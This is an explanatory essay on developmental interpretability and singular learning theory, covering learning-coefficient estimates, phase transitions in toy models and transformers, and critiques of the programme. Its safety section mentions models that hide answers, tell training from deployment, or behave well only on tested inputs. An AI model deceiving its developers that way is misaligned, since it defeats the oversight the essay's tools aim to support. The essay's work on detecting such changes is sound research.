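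This is plausible, though Murfet called it a guess. It also means that a smooth loss curve is not evidence against the hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from measuring parts of a network. One such measurement is the weight-restricted LLC. To estimate it for a single attention head, researchers freeze all the other weights, treat the head's weights as the parameters of a smaller model, and estimate that model's LLC. If the head goes through its own transition, the estimate should change even when the overall loss curve stays smooth.

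### Transitions or generalisation

In her review, Kosoy called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment agendas, partly because it tries to understand deep learning directly with a powerful mathematical tool. One of her reservations, all of which she described as minor, was that she was not convinced transitions should be the central object of study. SLT might explain generalisation, meaning how a network performs on data it has not seen, whether or not there are transitions, and she thought this alone should be central.

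The connection to generalisation follows from the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data so far. When one more example arrives, the free energy therefore rises by the model's loss on an example it had not yet seen. That rise is about

L + λ/n

because adding one data point increases n by 1 and log n by about 1/n. L is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, and λ/n is the extra loss from having only n examples. With 10,000 examples, a solution with λ = 10 has an extra loss of 0.001, and one with λ = 40 has an extra loss of 0.004. Doubling the data halves both.

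Nothing in this calculation requires a transition, which supports Kosoy's point. But the result has limits, some of which Murfet described on AXRP. The formula describes a prediction averaged over the whole posterior, whereas SGD produces one network, and nobody had systematically worked out how the two are related. The new example must also come from the same source as the training data.

That restriction weakens one of Kosoy's reasons for the change of focus. She wanted to know what conditions would guarantee that an alignment method generalises correctly, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. Many failures that worry alignment researchers would happen in circumstances unlike training, and λ/n does not measure them. Her other reason was more speculative. If human behaviour comes from human values through a learning process that generalises in a similar way, a universal theory of generalisation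 might help researchers infer those values, or at least define them. She also noted that SLT covers singular models in general and does not yet explain what is special about neural network architectures.

The programme later moved closer to her view. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues put generalisation in the title of their 2025 position paper, and one of the key questions in a later agenda, *slt for ai safety*, is how learned algorithms generalise when the data change.

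### Detecting dangerous changes

The founders begin their safety argument by observing that researchers have not agreed on how to align a highly capable AI system built from neural networks, but that many proposals depend on interpretability. Some require researchers to tell whether a model has worked out an answer and then hidden it. Others require them to see which concepts a model uses when it plans, or whether it can distinguish training from deployment.

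The founders argue that testing a model's outputs is not enough for this, and they compare the problem with program verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that software does what it should. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. A language model accepts far more inputs, and a deceptive one might behave well on exactly the ones its developers thought to try.

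In its modest form, Hoogland and colleagues' proposal is for researchers to detect when a network's structure changes during training, find out which weights are involved, and work out how the change fits in with existing structures. They could then tell evaluators and mechanistic interpretability researchers when and where to look. For example, a researcher who knew the short window in which induction heads form, and which heads had changed, could ignore nearly all of the checkpoints and most of the network. The founders expected this to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe.

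Ideally, developers would also intervene before a dangerous capability or misaligned value forms, or abort the training run. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023), a page that collects posts on the subject, describes the aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

Prevention requires much more of the tools than the rest does. A jump in the LLC shows that something has changed, but a model learning to deceive and a model learning to count might produce similar jumps. A reader of Timaeus's announcement objected that only understanding transitions sounded useful for alignment, because signals that merely detected or located them would be "firing all the time". The modest case still holds if other interpretability tools are good enough to examine whatever has changed. But to stop a dangerous capability from forming, developers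 would have to recognise it while it was still incomplete, or return to an earlier checkpoint and train differently from there.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that the founders had undersold their case. He argued that a network changes slowly and continuously between transitions, so outside observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have plenty of warning. At a transition, it changes suddenly and extrapolation fails, which makes transitions the moments that matter most for safety.

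His argument does not require most of a network's structure to form in transitions. Even if 95 per cent of it grew gradually, the rest could still contain the changes that catch developers unprepared. In that respect his argument is stronger than the founders' own, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that transitions are worth watching for. It does not show that a list of them would explain the finished network. It also assumes that gradual changes are visible from outside. A structure could grow slowly for a long time without affecting the outputs, so watching the model's behaviour would not reveal it.

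Mikhail Samin described something similar in another comment, asking whether researchers would be able to discover the conditions that lead to a transition before it happens. His example was grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Samin speculated that training might be moving the weights towards the correct algorithm all along, but that the algorithm has little effect on the output until it is nearly right. Further adjustments would then start to improve performance, and the rest would follow quickly. Most of the process would therefore happen before the jump in performance.

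Murfet found the intuition reasonable but had no strong opinion on it. He replied that performance on training and test data is a lagging indicator. In the toy model of superposition, the learning coefficient seemed to show that a transition was under way earlier than performance did. He did not know whether it would give a signal early enough in Samin's scenario. He also guessed that the information needed to understand a new structure is available at the transition, so researchers would not have to go back and watch it form step by step. That would help with interpretability but not with prevention, which depends on an early signal.

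Samin had also asked whether this kind of foresight would help to advance AI capabilities, but Murfet's reply did not address this. A tool that shows which abilities a network is about to acquire, and what conditions lead to them, would help developers produce those abilities faster. On Manifund, the team judged the risk to be "quite low for the next year", was less confident about the longer term, and declined to describe how harm might occur. Its plan included a confidential assessment of the risk. Under the October announcement, Timaeus added that it did not publish by default and would decide project by project.

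On AXRP in 2024, Murfet said that whether this research could make AI more dangerous depends on what limits AI progress. If developers can reach dangerous levels of capability without any deep new insight, he argued, more theory makes little difference to the danger. If progress stalls for lack of such an insight, a theory of how data gives rise to structure might supply it, and he said he would then have to reconsider. He favoured going ahead because capabilities had so far advanced with essentially no theory, while alignment might be impossible without it. He warned that this answer could look foolish within six months. He also said it would be extremely embarrassing to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

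### Training history as a transcript

The ambitious form of the proposal concerns what kind of thing a trained network is. The founders took their guiding intuition from the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches statements with types of program, and proofs with programs. For example, the statement "A implies B" corresponds to the type of a program that takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B, so writing such a program proves the statement.

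The statement "A implies that B implies A" is true whatever A and B are, and each of the three steps in its proof adds a piece to the program.

| Step in the proof | Program so far |
|---|---|
| Assume A and B; then A holds | x |
| So, still assuming A, B implies A | take y and return x |
| So A implies that B implies A | take x, then take y and return x |

The correspondence covers every program in the simply typed lambda calculus, a small language in which programmers build everything from basic pieces with a fixed set of rules. Each finished program contains a complete record of how someone could have built it, and reading it from the inside outwards gives the steps of the proof in order.

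Hoogland and colleagues hoped to understand a trained network in a similar way, with transitions in the role of the rules. In their account, SGD moves the network between regions of the loss landscape. Each region is governed by a particular singularity, which corresponds to a simpler model inside the full one, with some weights zero or tied to one another. For example, two neurons might do the same job until a transition gives them different ones. The list of these transitions would be the transcript, and would give the form of the network's "program". The content would be everything else the network has learned, which the founders expected to be more perceptual and to vary more between networks.

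The founders offered this as an intuition, and the comparison is loose in several places. The lambda calculus has only a few rules, all known in advance, but nobody has such a list for neural networks. A lambda program keeps every step of its construction, while a network's final weights may not preserve its history, so researchers need checkpoints. Training can also remove structures that formed earlier. A transcript of training would then include structures that are no longer in the network, and some later steps might make sense only in light of them.

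Two of the founders' central questions were what the right mathematical theory of the emerging structure is and how the structures researchers observe are related to changes in the geometry of singularities. They left open whether the theory would involve circuits or "something else entirely". The only work they could cite in support of the Curry–Howard idea was preliminary and concerned a different class of singular learning machines. The safety case for detecting changes does not depend on that idea or on answers to the two questions.

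### Four ways to fail

The premises alone do not establish the conclusion. Even if most structure forms in transitions, researchers must still be able to understand each transition and combine the results. The founders recognised this and named four "axes of failure" for their agenda.

Transitions might be too infrequent. Induction heads would form in one, but a model would acquire nearly everything else gradually, such as its vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of chemistry. A researcher who had explained every transition would then understand a few striking mechanisms well but almost nothing about the rest of the network.

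Transitions might also be too frequent. If a model had 1,000 attention heads and each went through ten transitions, researchers would have 10,000 events to examine, many of them overlapping, and no good way to decide which to look at first. Following the transitions would then be no simpler than studying the network directly.

Murfet did not expect this to be a problem in practice. In the comments on Timaeus's announcement, he suggested that transitions fall along a spectrum of scale, with the onset of in-context learning near the large end and the rearrangement of a few features near the small end. Researchers would find the large ones first and work their way down as their tools improved. They would not be overwhelmed by small transitions, because those are hard to see. But he described another way the programme could fail. The spectrum might have a gap, with a few large transitions that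 are obvious without any new theory, and then nothing until the very small ones. If everything relevant to alignment were among the small ones, finding it could take a great deal of computing power or much more sophisticated ideas.

Transitions that were too large would cause a different problem. If every layer of a network changed at once halfway through training, and no part of the change made sense without the others, a researcher comparing the checkpoints before and after would have two whole networks to interpret instead of one. The example that inspired the programme, the onset of in-context learning, gives some reason for concern, because Murfet described it as dramatically changing how the whole network computes.

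Hoogland and colleagues had more evidence against this possibility than against the others. They cited Li and colleagues, who found that networks can perform very well even when training can change the parameters only within a space of very few dimensions. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that a network that sorts inputs into k categories tends to learn within a slowly changing space of k dimensions. A network that sorts images into ten categories would therefore tend to learn within ten dimensions, even if it had millions of parameters. Hoogland and colleagues also mentioned work on fine-tuning and on pruning, in which engineers delete many of a network's weights with little loss of performance.

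These findings suggest that learning is simpler than the number of parameters implies, but not all of them show that it is local. A single direction in parameter space can involve every weight in the network, so a change confined to ten dimensions could still affect all the layers. The evidence from pruning is more relevant to locality because it concerns individual weights.

The last possibility was that transitions are too isolated. A team might explain 500 structures one by one, such as those that close brackets, recall capital cities or spot sarcasm. It might still be unable to predict how the model will respond to a prompt that involves a dozen of them, because it does not know how they interact. The founders gave no evidence against this possibility in the post, though they said they had varying degrees of confidence about each of the four.

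All four concern the size, number and arrangement of transitions. None covers the possibility that the changes seen in training are not SLT's transitions, or that they differ too much between networks for one study to help with the next. The founders treated both possibilities as open questions, although either would also damage the argument if true.

### The plan and its six-month test

The near-term plan had two phases. Phase 1 was six months of "sanity checks" on examples of transitions, using existing tools. In phase 2, the researchers would develop new theoretical and experimental measures to learn more about the structures forming in each transition.

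Phase 1 began with the toy model of superposition, where the founders already had preliminary results, and continued with a similar analysis of induction heads. After that, they planned to study a range of networks known to contain circuits, from image models to models of computer code. In each network, they would use several measures to look for transitions, including the training and test loss, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation. They would save checkpoints at the transitions, examine them with mechanistic interpretability methods, and compare the results with the circuits in the finished network.

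They also wanted to sort the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones. The first two are standard terms in Thom's theory of sudden change. If you press the ends of a plastic ruler together, the force is the control variable and the shape of the ruler is the state variable. As the force increases smoothly, the ruler stays straight for a while and then suddenly buckles. In a network, slow drift in some weights might cause others to change abruptly. Knowing which weights were which would help explain why a transition happened when it did.

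The founders expected to know by the end of the six months whether the programme "has legs". On Manifund they made the stronger claim that they expected to have enough evidence to confirm its viability. They did not say what result would count against the programme, or how much structure would have to form in transitions for it to be viable.

The choice of examples also limited what phase 1 could establish. The researchers could use known transitions and networks with known circuits to test whether their measures worked and whether SLT described those cases well. They could learn much less about how common transitions are, because they had chosen networks where they had reason to expect structure. To estimate how much of a network's structure forms suddenly, they would have needed to pick structures without regard to how they formed, then check how each one had developed.

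Timaeus, the organisation that grew out of the proposal, later declared the test a success. In a further request for funding, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it reported that it had confirmed that transitions are real and that its tools could detect them in simple models. Murfet was more guarded when he spoke to AXRP in May 2024. He called the original idea "quite a speculative proposal" and thought it had become much less so, but said it was still unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models.

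## Two meanings of "phase transition"

When Timaeus announced its founding in October 2023, it described the existence of phase transitions in neural network training as established. A reader asked in the comments whether that was true of any network bigger than a toy. The reader knew of many S-shaped loss curves (flat, then steep, then flat again), but of no clear case that met the physicist's definition. The reader wanted people who write "phase transition" to say whether they mean only that they saw such a curve, as they often do, or are making a claim about the mechanism, as some are, which needs more evidence.

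### Three claims and their evidence

A smooth change is a useful baseline. Suppose a model has one parameter w, whose correct value is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − w)². If w starts near zero, each small step of gradient descent removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the loss falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off.

If the output is a product, w₁w₂, which should equal 1, and both parameters start at 0.01, neither moves much at first because the slope for each contains the other as a factor. With small steps, the product p follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), the equation of an S-shaped curve. It takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 2.2 to reach 0.9, during which the loss drops from 81 per cent of its starting value to 1 per cent. The reader suspected that induction heads produce an S-curve through such an effect, in which several components have to develop together.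 If so, the curve probably has nothing to do with the change in the minima of some energy that the physicist's definition requires.

Murfet replied by distinguishing training transitions from Bayesian ones. He defines training transitions using critical points, which are parameter settings where the loss has zero slope in every direction. These include the bottoms of valleys and saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In a training transition, one critical point strongly influences the path of SGD for a while, and then another does. The clearest sign is two plateaus in the loss with a drop between them. The two-parameter model has such a transition, because training lingers near the saddle at w₁ = w₂ = 0 before moving to the valley where w₁w₂ = 1.

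A Bayesian phase transition is a change in the posterior, so a loss curve cannot establish that one occurred. To show that one occurred, researchers have to sample the posterior at different amounts of data, or calculate from losses and LLCs that the free energies of two regions cross.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | One-parameter model | Induction heads, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped loss curve | A plateau, a steep fall and another plateau | No | Only a small bump |
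| Training transition | A path that stays near one critical point, then near another | No, there is only one critical point | Plausible, but without clear plateaus |
| Bayesian phase transition | A shift of the posterior between regions as data are added | No, the posterior narrows smoothly | Not established |

Murfet connected the last two claims through the critical points. According to SLT, these also dominate the regions where the posterior concentrates. One can therefore ask whether a training transition from a critical point α to another, β, has a Bayesian transition "standing behind it". If β has the lower loss, the free energy formula gives a crossing at

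n / log n = (increase in LLC) / (decrease in loss)

when one ignores the terms that do not grow with n. The equation has a solution only if the LLC rises. If the LLC falls along with the loss, β has the lower free energy at every n, and the posterior never switches. So at large n, Murfet wrote, a failure of the LLC to rise is the only real obstruction to a Bayesian counterpart. He conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks larger than toys, though he thought people could be reasonably confident that they exist.

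### Six features in two dimensions

The best evidence he had came from a paper published that month. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had built at Anthropic. In the version they examined most closely, the network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to restore the six. Its output is

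ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the input, W is a table of 12 weights and b is a list of six biases. Only one of the six features is active in each example, with a value drawn evenly from between 0 and 1.

Each feature has its own arrow in a plane, given by one column of W. To store a feature with value 0.5, the network goes halfway along that feature's arrow. To read the feature back, it measures how far the stored point lies along the arrow, multiplies this by the arrow's length, adds a bias and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU). Features interfere if their arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. Arrows at right angles do not interfere, and the ReLU removes the interference between arrows that are further apart.

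Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, therefore store four features perfectly and leave out the other two. This square arrangement has a loss of 0.111. A regular pentagon stores five features, but neighboring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so they interfere. A negative bias suppresses most of the interference but also turns any value below about 0.21 into zero. A hexagon stores all six features but turns values below about 0.35 into zero.

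Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points. For six features they listed 18 families, most of them variants of the square. In some, a large negative bias switches off one or more corners. In others, the network always outputs 1/12, the average value, for a feature it does not store. They did not claim the list was complete.

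They also worked out exact LLCs for three of the families.

| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with the average as output for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

These values come from counting the directions in parameter space that change the loss. The network has 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and the LLC is 17/2. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. They make up three parameters, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 14/2.

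### The posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon

Chen and colleagues used exact losses and LLCs to predict that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 data points. They then drew samples from the posterior at a range of data sizes, using ten data sets for each size. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the figure that the arrows formed and the number of positive biases. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points.

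The agreement is close, but it depends on more than the LLC. Without the constant terms, the formula would put the switch at about 445. The rest comes from the prior, which makes large weights and biases less probable and so makes the hexagon less favored. Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are not well understood, and they assume the prior makes the leading contribution.

The switch is also more gradual than the word "transition" suggests. By their figures, the odds favor the pentagon by about 6 to 1 at 500 data points and the hexagon by about 6 to 1 at 700. At 1,000 data points, the odds for the hexagon should exceed 1,000 to 1, yet one run at that size produced a small cluster of pentagons. The calculation leaves out random variation between data sets, which may explain the pentagons.

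The test works only for a limited range of data sizes. Below about 400 data points, many samples don't resemble any of the known figures. At 4,000, the sampling program gets stuck near its starting point, and its samples no longer reflect the true posterior. Results for smaller versions of the model also matched the theory. With four features, the square dominated at every data size, and with five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon.

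### What SGD did

For the training experiments, Chen and colleagues fixed the data set at 1,000 examples and trained with SGD in batches of 20. They started one set of runs close to a square, so that training would pass through high-loss critical points early on. Of the runs from 30 random seeds, only seven had a transition, and an appendix shows all seven. A second set of 400 runs started from posterior samples at 100 data points. In both sets, the plateaus in the loss matched the known critical points.

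One typical run went from a square with one corner switched off to a square with all four corners working, and then to a pentagon. At each step the loss fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose. Plotted together, the two curves form what Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They observed eight different transitions, and the estimated LLC rose in all of them.

The estimates were rough. Even with settings tuned to each group of critical points, the estimator gave 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.0 for the hexagon and 9.9 for the pentagon with the extra output, while the true values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5. For the most degenerate squares, the untuned estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, because the sampler moved into regions of lower loss. The order of the estimates was mostly right, and the argument depends only on the order. But seven of the eight transitions begin at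 a type of square, and with six features Chen and colleagues have no exact LLC for squares. The loss there is also less smooth than standard SLT assumes.

From these results they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that the training transitions of neural networks have Bayesian phase transitions between the same two critical points. Their comparison of free energy curves appeared to support this for six of the eight transitions and was inconclusive for the other two. The hypothesis does not claim the converse, because a Bayesian transition need not occur in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier.

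The pentagon-to-hexagon switch, for example, was the clearest transition in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the posterior is mostly at the hexagon. But none of the SGD transitions that Chen and colleagues observed led there. The match between the two processes is therefore looser than the paper's summary might suggest. SGD and the posterior share a set of critical points, and both move towards lower loss and higher LLC, but the posterior's switches did not predict which moves SGD would make.

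### What a link would have to explain

In her review, Kosoy wrote that SLT was missing a link from Bayesian learning to SGD and an account of what is special about real architectures. She thought that if researchers found both, SLT would straightforwardly become the theory for understanding deep learning, and maybe learning in general.

SLT researchers have mostly answered the first point with a method that Lee and colleagues describe as going "from SGD to Bayes and back again". The method is to model training as if it were Bayesian learning, use SLT to predict what should happen, and test the prediction on networks trained in the ordinary way. This makes the Bayesian picture useful without explaining why it should apply. If a prediction fails, it could be because SLT's approximations are poor or because SGD does not behave like the posterior, and the method alone is not enough to tell which.

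Murfet had largely conceded Kosoy's second point before she wrote her review, in an exchange with Joar Skalse. He said the only SLT results specific to neural networks were learning coefficients for some simple types: networks with the smooth activation function tanh, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks. He did not think anyone understood what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general.

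### Skalse's criticism

That exchange followed Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, published in November 2023, which disputes the claim that SLT explains generalisation. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images, whereas a polynomial with as many free coefficients, fitted to as many points, should by default do badly. Any explanation of generalisation has to account for this difference, and Skalse argued that SLT leaves out the two things that determine it: the prior and the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting.

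He illustrated the point with a model that has 15 parameters and learns polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claimed the model would be biased towards complicated polynomials because they have more flat directions around them.

Murfet was not sure which polynomial had the lower LLC, and the example does not seem to work as intended. A squared product of parameters adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient whether or not its correct value is zero. If the inputs vary enough to tell the polynomials apart, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so every polynomial in the model has an LLC of 5/2 and they differ only in multiplicity. But in other models, the intuitively simpler function can have the higher LLC. Murfet agreed that one could build such a model, and Lau and colleagues' lookup-table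 example is one.

Murfet then split the puzzle of generalisation in two. One part is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, when BIC suggests that it should not. He thought SLT came close to answering this, subject to open questions about SGD and about limits with infinite data. The other part is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. SLT was "far from resolving" that, he wrote, though it did restate the problem. If one draws a single parameter setting from the posterior, its expected error on new data is about

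L + (λ + ν) / n

where ν is the singular fluctuation. The question then becomes why L, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data.

Skalse fully agreed with this description of his criticism. He accepted that the restatement was not trivial, but thought that studying the parameter-function map would get closer to an answer. His own explanation is that simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complex ones, and that SGD resembles random sampling from the settings that fit the data. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, commented that such an investigation also concerns singular models and could count as part of SLT.

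Murfet also admitted that some people had left the 2023 meetings believing that SLT had solved the second part, and he called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the introductory posts that Skalse criticised, defended its title by saying that almost nobody had heard of SLT at the time. Carroll suspected that low LLC and simplicity in the ordinary sense go together in practice. Skalse agreed that they almost certainly do for neural networks, but objected that the mathematics of SLT does not show it.

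This criticism has limited force against developmental interpretability as the founders first described it. Skalse himself thought SLT a good candidate for explaining sudden changes in training. Murfet said he saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, not, for now, in explaining generalisation. The criticism matters more for the programme's later work on generalisation.

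The two also disagreed about SGD. Skalse did not mind that SLT treats networks as Bayesian learners, because he thought experiments had shown gradient descent to be quite similar to Bayesian sampling. Murfet believed they probably differed more than Skalse thought. Another commenter agreed with Murfet and cited networks that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic. These networks sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists, and the commenter saw no way to explain this without a sharp distinction between SGD and sampling.

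Skalse's other main objection was that SLT's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where older theories already explain generalisation. Murfet answered that how much data is enough is an empirical question, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well on the toy model with a few hundred data points. He left open whether it would also work for large language models. A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, gives a reason to doubt this, because with finite data the error in SLT's approximation can be very large in models with many parameters, and might even grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The toy model had 18 parameters, so its results cannot show whether this happens in large models.

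### Tests since 2023

Some later studies use the Bayesian picture to predict something other than a rise in the LLC. Lee and colleagues looked at influence, meaning how much the loss on one example changes when another example gets more weight in training. In Bayesian terms, this depends on how the losses on the two examples vary together across the posterior. Suppose the posterior is split between two regions, with probability π in one and 1 − π in the other. The covariance then includes the extra term

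π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

where each difference is between the average losses in the two regions. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the split is even and only 0.0475 when it is 95 to 5. Influence may therefore peak during a transition, and it may also change sign.

They tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns facts about living things. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Giving more weight to the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows early on, but did harm later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern, and leaving out an example briefly had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

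This is a more demanding test than opposing staircases, because under a static view, influence cannot change sign. But Lee and colleagues also derived similar influence curves by solving the training of such linear networks mathematically. The experiment confirms the prediction but does not show that a Bayesian transition caused the peaks.

In January 2026, Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They replace the loss with regret, the difference between the reward the agent can expect and the best it could achieve. They define a generalised posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is the regret at parameter setting w, estimated from n recorded episodes.

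The recorded episodes may come from earlier versions of the agent, so the estimate has to correct for this. If the current setting is twice as likely as the old one to produce an episode's actions, that episode counts double. The correction requires only the probabilities of the actions, because the environment's probabilities cancel out. Elliott and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a version of the free energy formula holds for this posterior, with an LLC that comes from the geometry of the regret. They predicted that training would move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

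They tested the prediction with an agent that moves around a small grid to reach a piece of cheese. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left region by a fixed route that passed through the cheese if possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At both transitions the regret fell rapidly and the estimated LLC rose.

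The result shows that the pattern also occurs outside learning from labelled data. It also matters for safety because an agent in the second stage looks competent whenever the cheese is in the corner. But as evidence about SGD, it has the same limits as the toy model. The theorem concerns the posterior. It allows any sequence of earlier agents to have collected the data, but it treats each episode as independent of the others. In real training, what happens in one episode affects the agent that produces the next. The standard training rule follows the slope of the same regret estimate, so SGD and the posterior share a landscape here too, but the theorem does not describe SGD's path across it.

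The gap has therefore narrowed mainly through experiments. By 2026 researchers had seen loss or regret fall as the LLC rose in several quite different systems, but the link to SGD remained a conjecture. The pattern alone cannot confirm that conjecture, because SLT is not the only theory that predicts it. Chen and colleagues noted that other researchers, studying gradient descent directly, had already shown that deep linear networks tend to move from simple solutions to complex ones, and had found the same in at least one nonlinear model. A sharper test would use SLT to predict which transitions SGD will make and which, like the move from pentagon to hexagon, it will not.

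## Developmental stages in small transformers

To look for transitions in an ordinary training run, researchers need the LLC at successive checkpoints. They cannot calculate it for a transformer and must estimate it, so the case for stages depends on how reliable the estimates are.

### How researchers estimate the LLC

The free energy formula suggests finding λ by computing the free energy of a small region around the checkpoint, subtracting nL and dividing by log n. But nobody can compute the free energy of such a region in a large network, so Lau and colleagues used sampling. Their program starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps through parameter space. Each step moves the parameters towards lower loss on a small random batch of data, as SGD does, pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise to every parameter. The pull gets stronger as the parameters move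 further away. Statisticians call the method stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD.

The settings that the program visits usually have a higher loss than the checkpoint. The LLC estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data points and β is the inverse temperature, which the researchers choose. With a lower β, the noise can move the program to settings with higher loss.

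The volume law explains why this product gives λ. Near a minimum, the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than K is proportional to K^λ, so the volume at a rise of almost exactly K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The sampler visits each setting with that rise with probability proportional to exp(−nβK). Together, these factors give an average rise of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. The calculation ignores the pull, the logarithms in the general volume law and the error from limited sampling.

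Hoogland and colleagues used a multiplier nβ of 21.7 for their language model. If the samples' average loss were 2 above the checkpoint's, the estimate would be about 43. Lau and colleagues' theory recommends β = 1/log n, which gives a multiplier of about 72,000 for a million texts, but Hoogland and colleagues used the batch size, 100, in place of n. At the recommended value, the steps have to be so small that the loss gradient outweighs the noise, and the sampler then needs larger batches and longer runs to explore the region. But a small multiplier lets the sampler reach settings with a much higher loss than the checkpoint, while the LLC is defined using settings with almost the same loss. The estimates therefore describe the landscape at a coarser scale than the definition does.

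The result also depends on the step size, the strength of the pull, the number and length of the sampling runs (called chains), and how many early samples the researchers discard. If the loss has too much influence on each step, the estimate can grow without limit. If the steps are too small, the chain ends before the estimate has settled. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution nearby, as Chen and colleagues found in the toy model of superposition.

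To choose settings for estimating the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues tried a grid of them on a finished model and then checked the best ones on some earlier checkpoints, where sampling chains are often less stable. They ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of the language model. Training that model took about 6 GPU-hours, and estimating its LLC over the whole run took about 200 GPU-hours.

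The estimates for deep linear networks were accurate even when SGD had found the minimum. For other networks, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between closely related models. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, by changing one training setting at a time. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. Training loss reached zero in most of the runs, so comparing it would not have shown this difference.

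Estimates from the middle of training are harder to justify, because those checkpoints are not at a minimum and the sampler might be expected to drift toward lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when they pulled the sampler strongly enough toward the checkpoint, a result they admit is surprising. They suggest that the estimates may describe a different loss landscape, in which the checkpoint is at a critical point, but they leave the question open.

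### Ten stages in two models

Hoogland and colleagues' paper, which first appeared in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, follows two small transformers through training. One is a language model with 3.4 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, the design in which Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads. It was trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text.

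The regression model has 51,717 parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps on artificial data. Each sequence contains up to eight examples, and each example pairs four numbers with a fifth, which is a weighted sum of the four plus noise. The weights are hidden and differ between sequences, so the model can predict well only by inferring them from the earlier examples. This is a simple form of in-context learning for which statisticians know the best possible method.

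The researchers drew the boundaries between stages by plotting the estimated LLC against training time, smoothing the curve and looking for points where its slope was zero. The slope crosses zero at a peak or trough, but it may only come close to zero where the curve levels off and then continues in the same direction, so the researchers had to set a tolerance for what counts as a plateau. This procedure gave five stages in each model. The researchers then searched for changes in behaviour or structure that coincided with these stages.

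| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses word position and learns common sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | First-layer heads of the induction circuit start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer heads complete the circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
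| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights near the output shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | None |

The boundary at 900 steps in the language model has the strongest evidence, because two separate measurements change there. The first compares the model's predictions with how often each token follows each other token in the training data. The model scored best on this test at about step 900, only 0.3 above the lowest possible loss. The second measures how much the model depends on its positional embedding, the weights that encode where a token stands in the text. Setting these weights to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards.

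During LM2 the model became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux" and "Supreme". The heads that would later form the induction circuit also began to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal activity, before the circuit had any measurable effect on the model's outputs or on where its heads attended. Samin had hoped for this kind of early sign, although the researchers recognised these heads partly because they knew which ones later joined the circuit.

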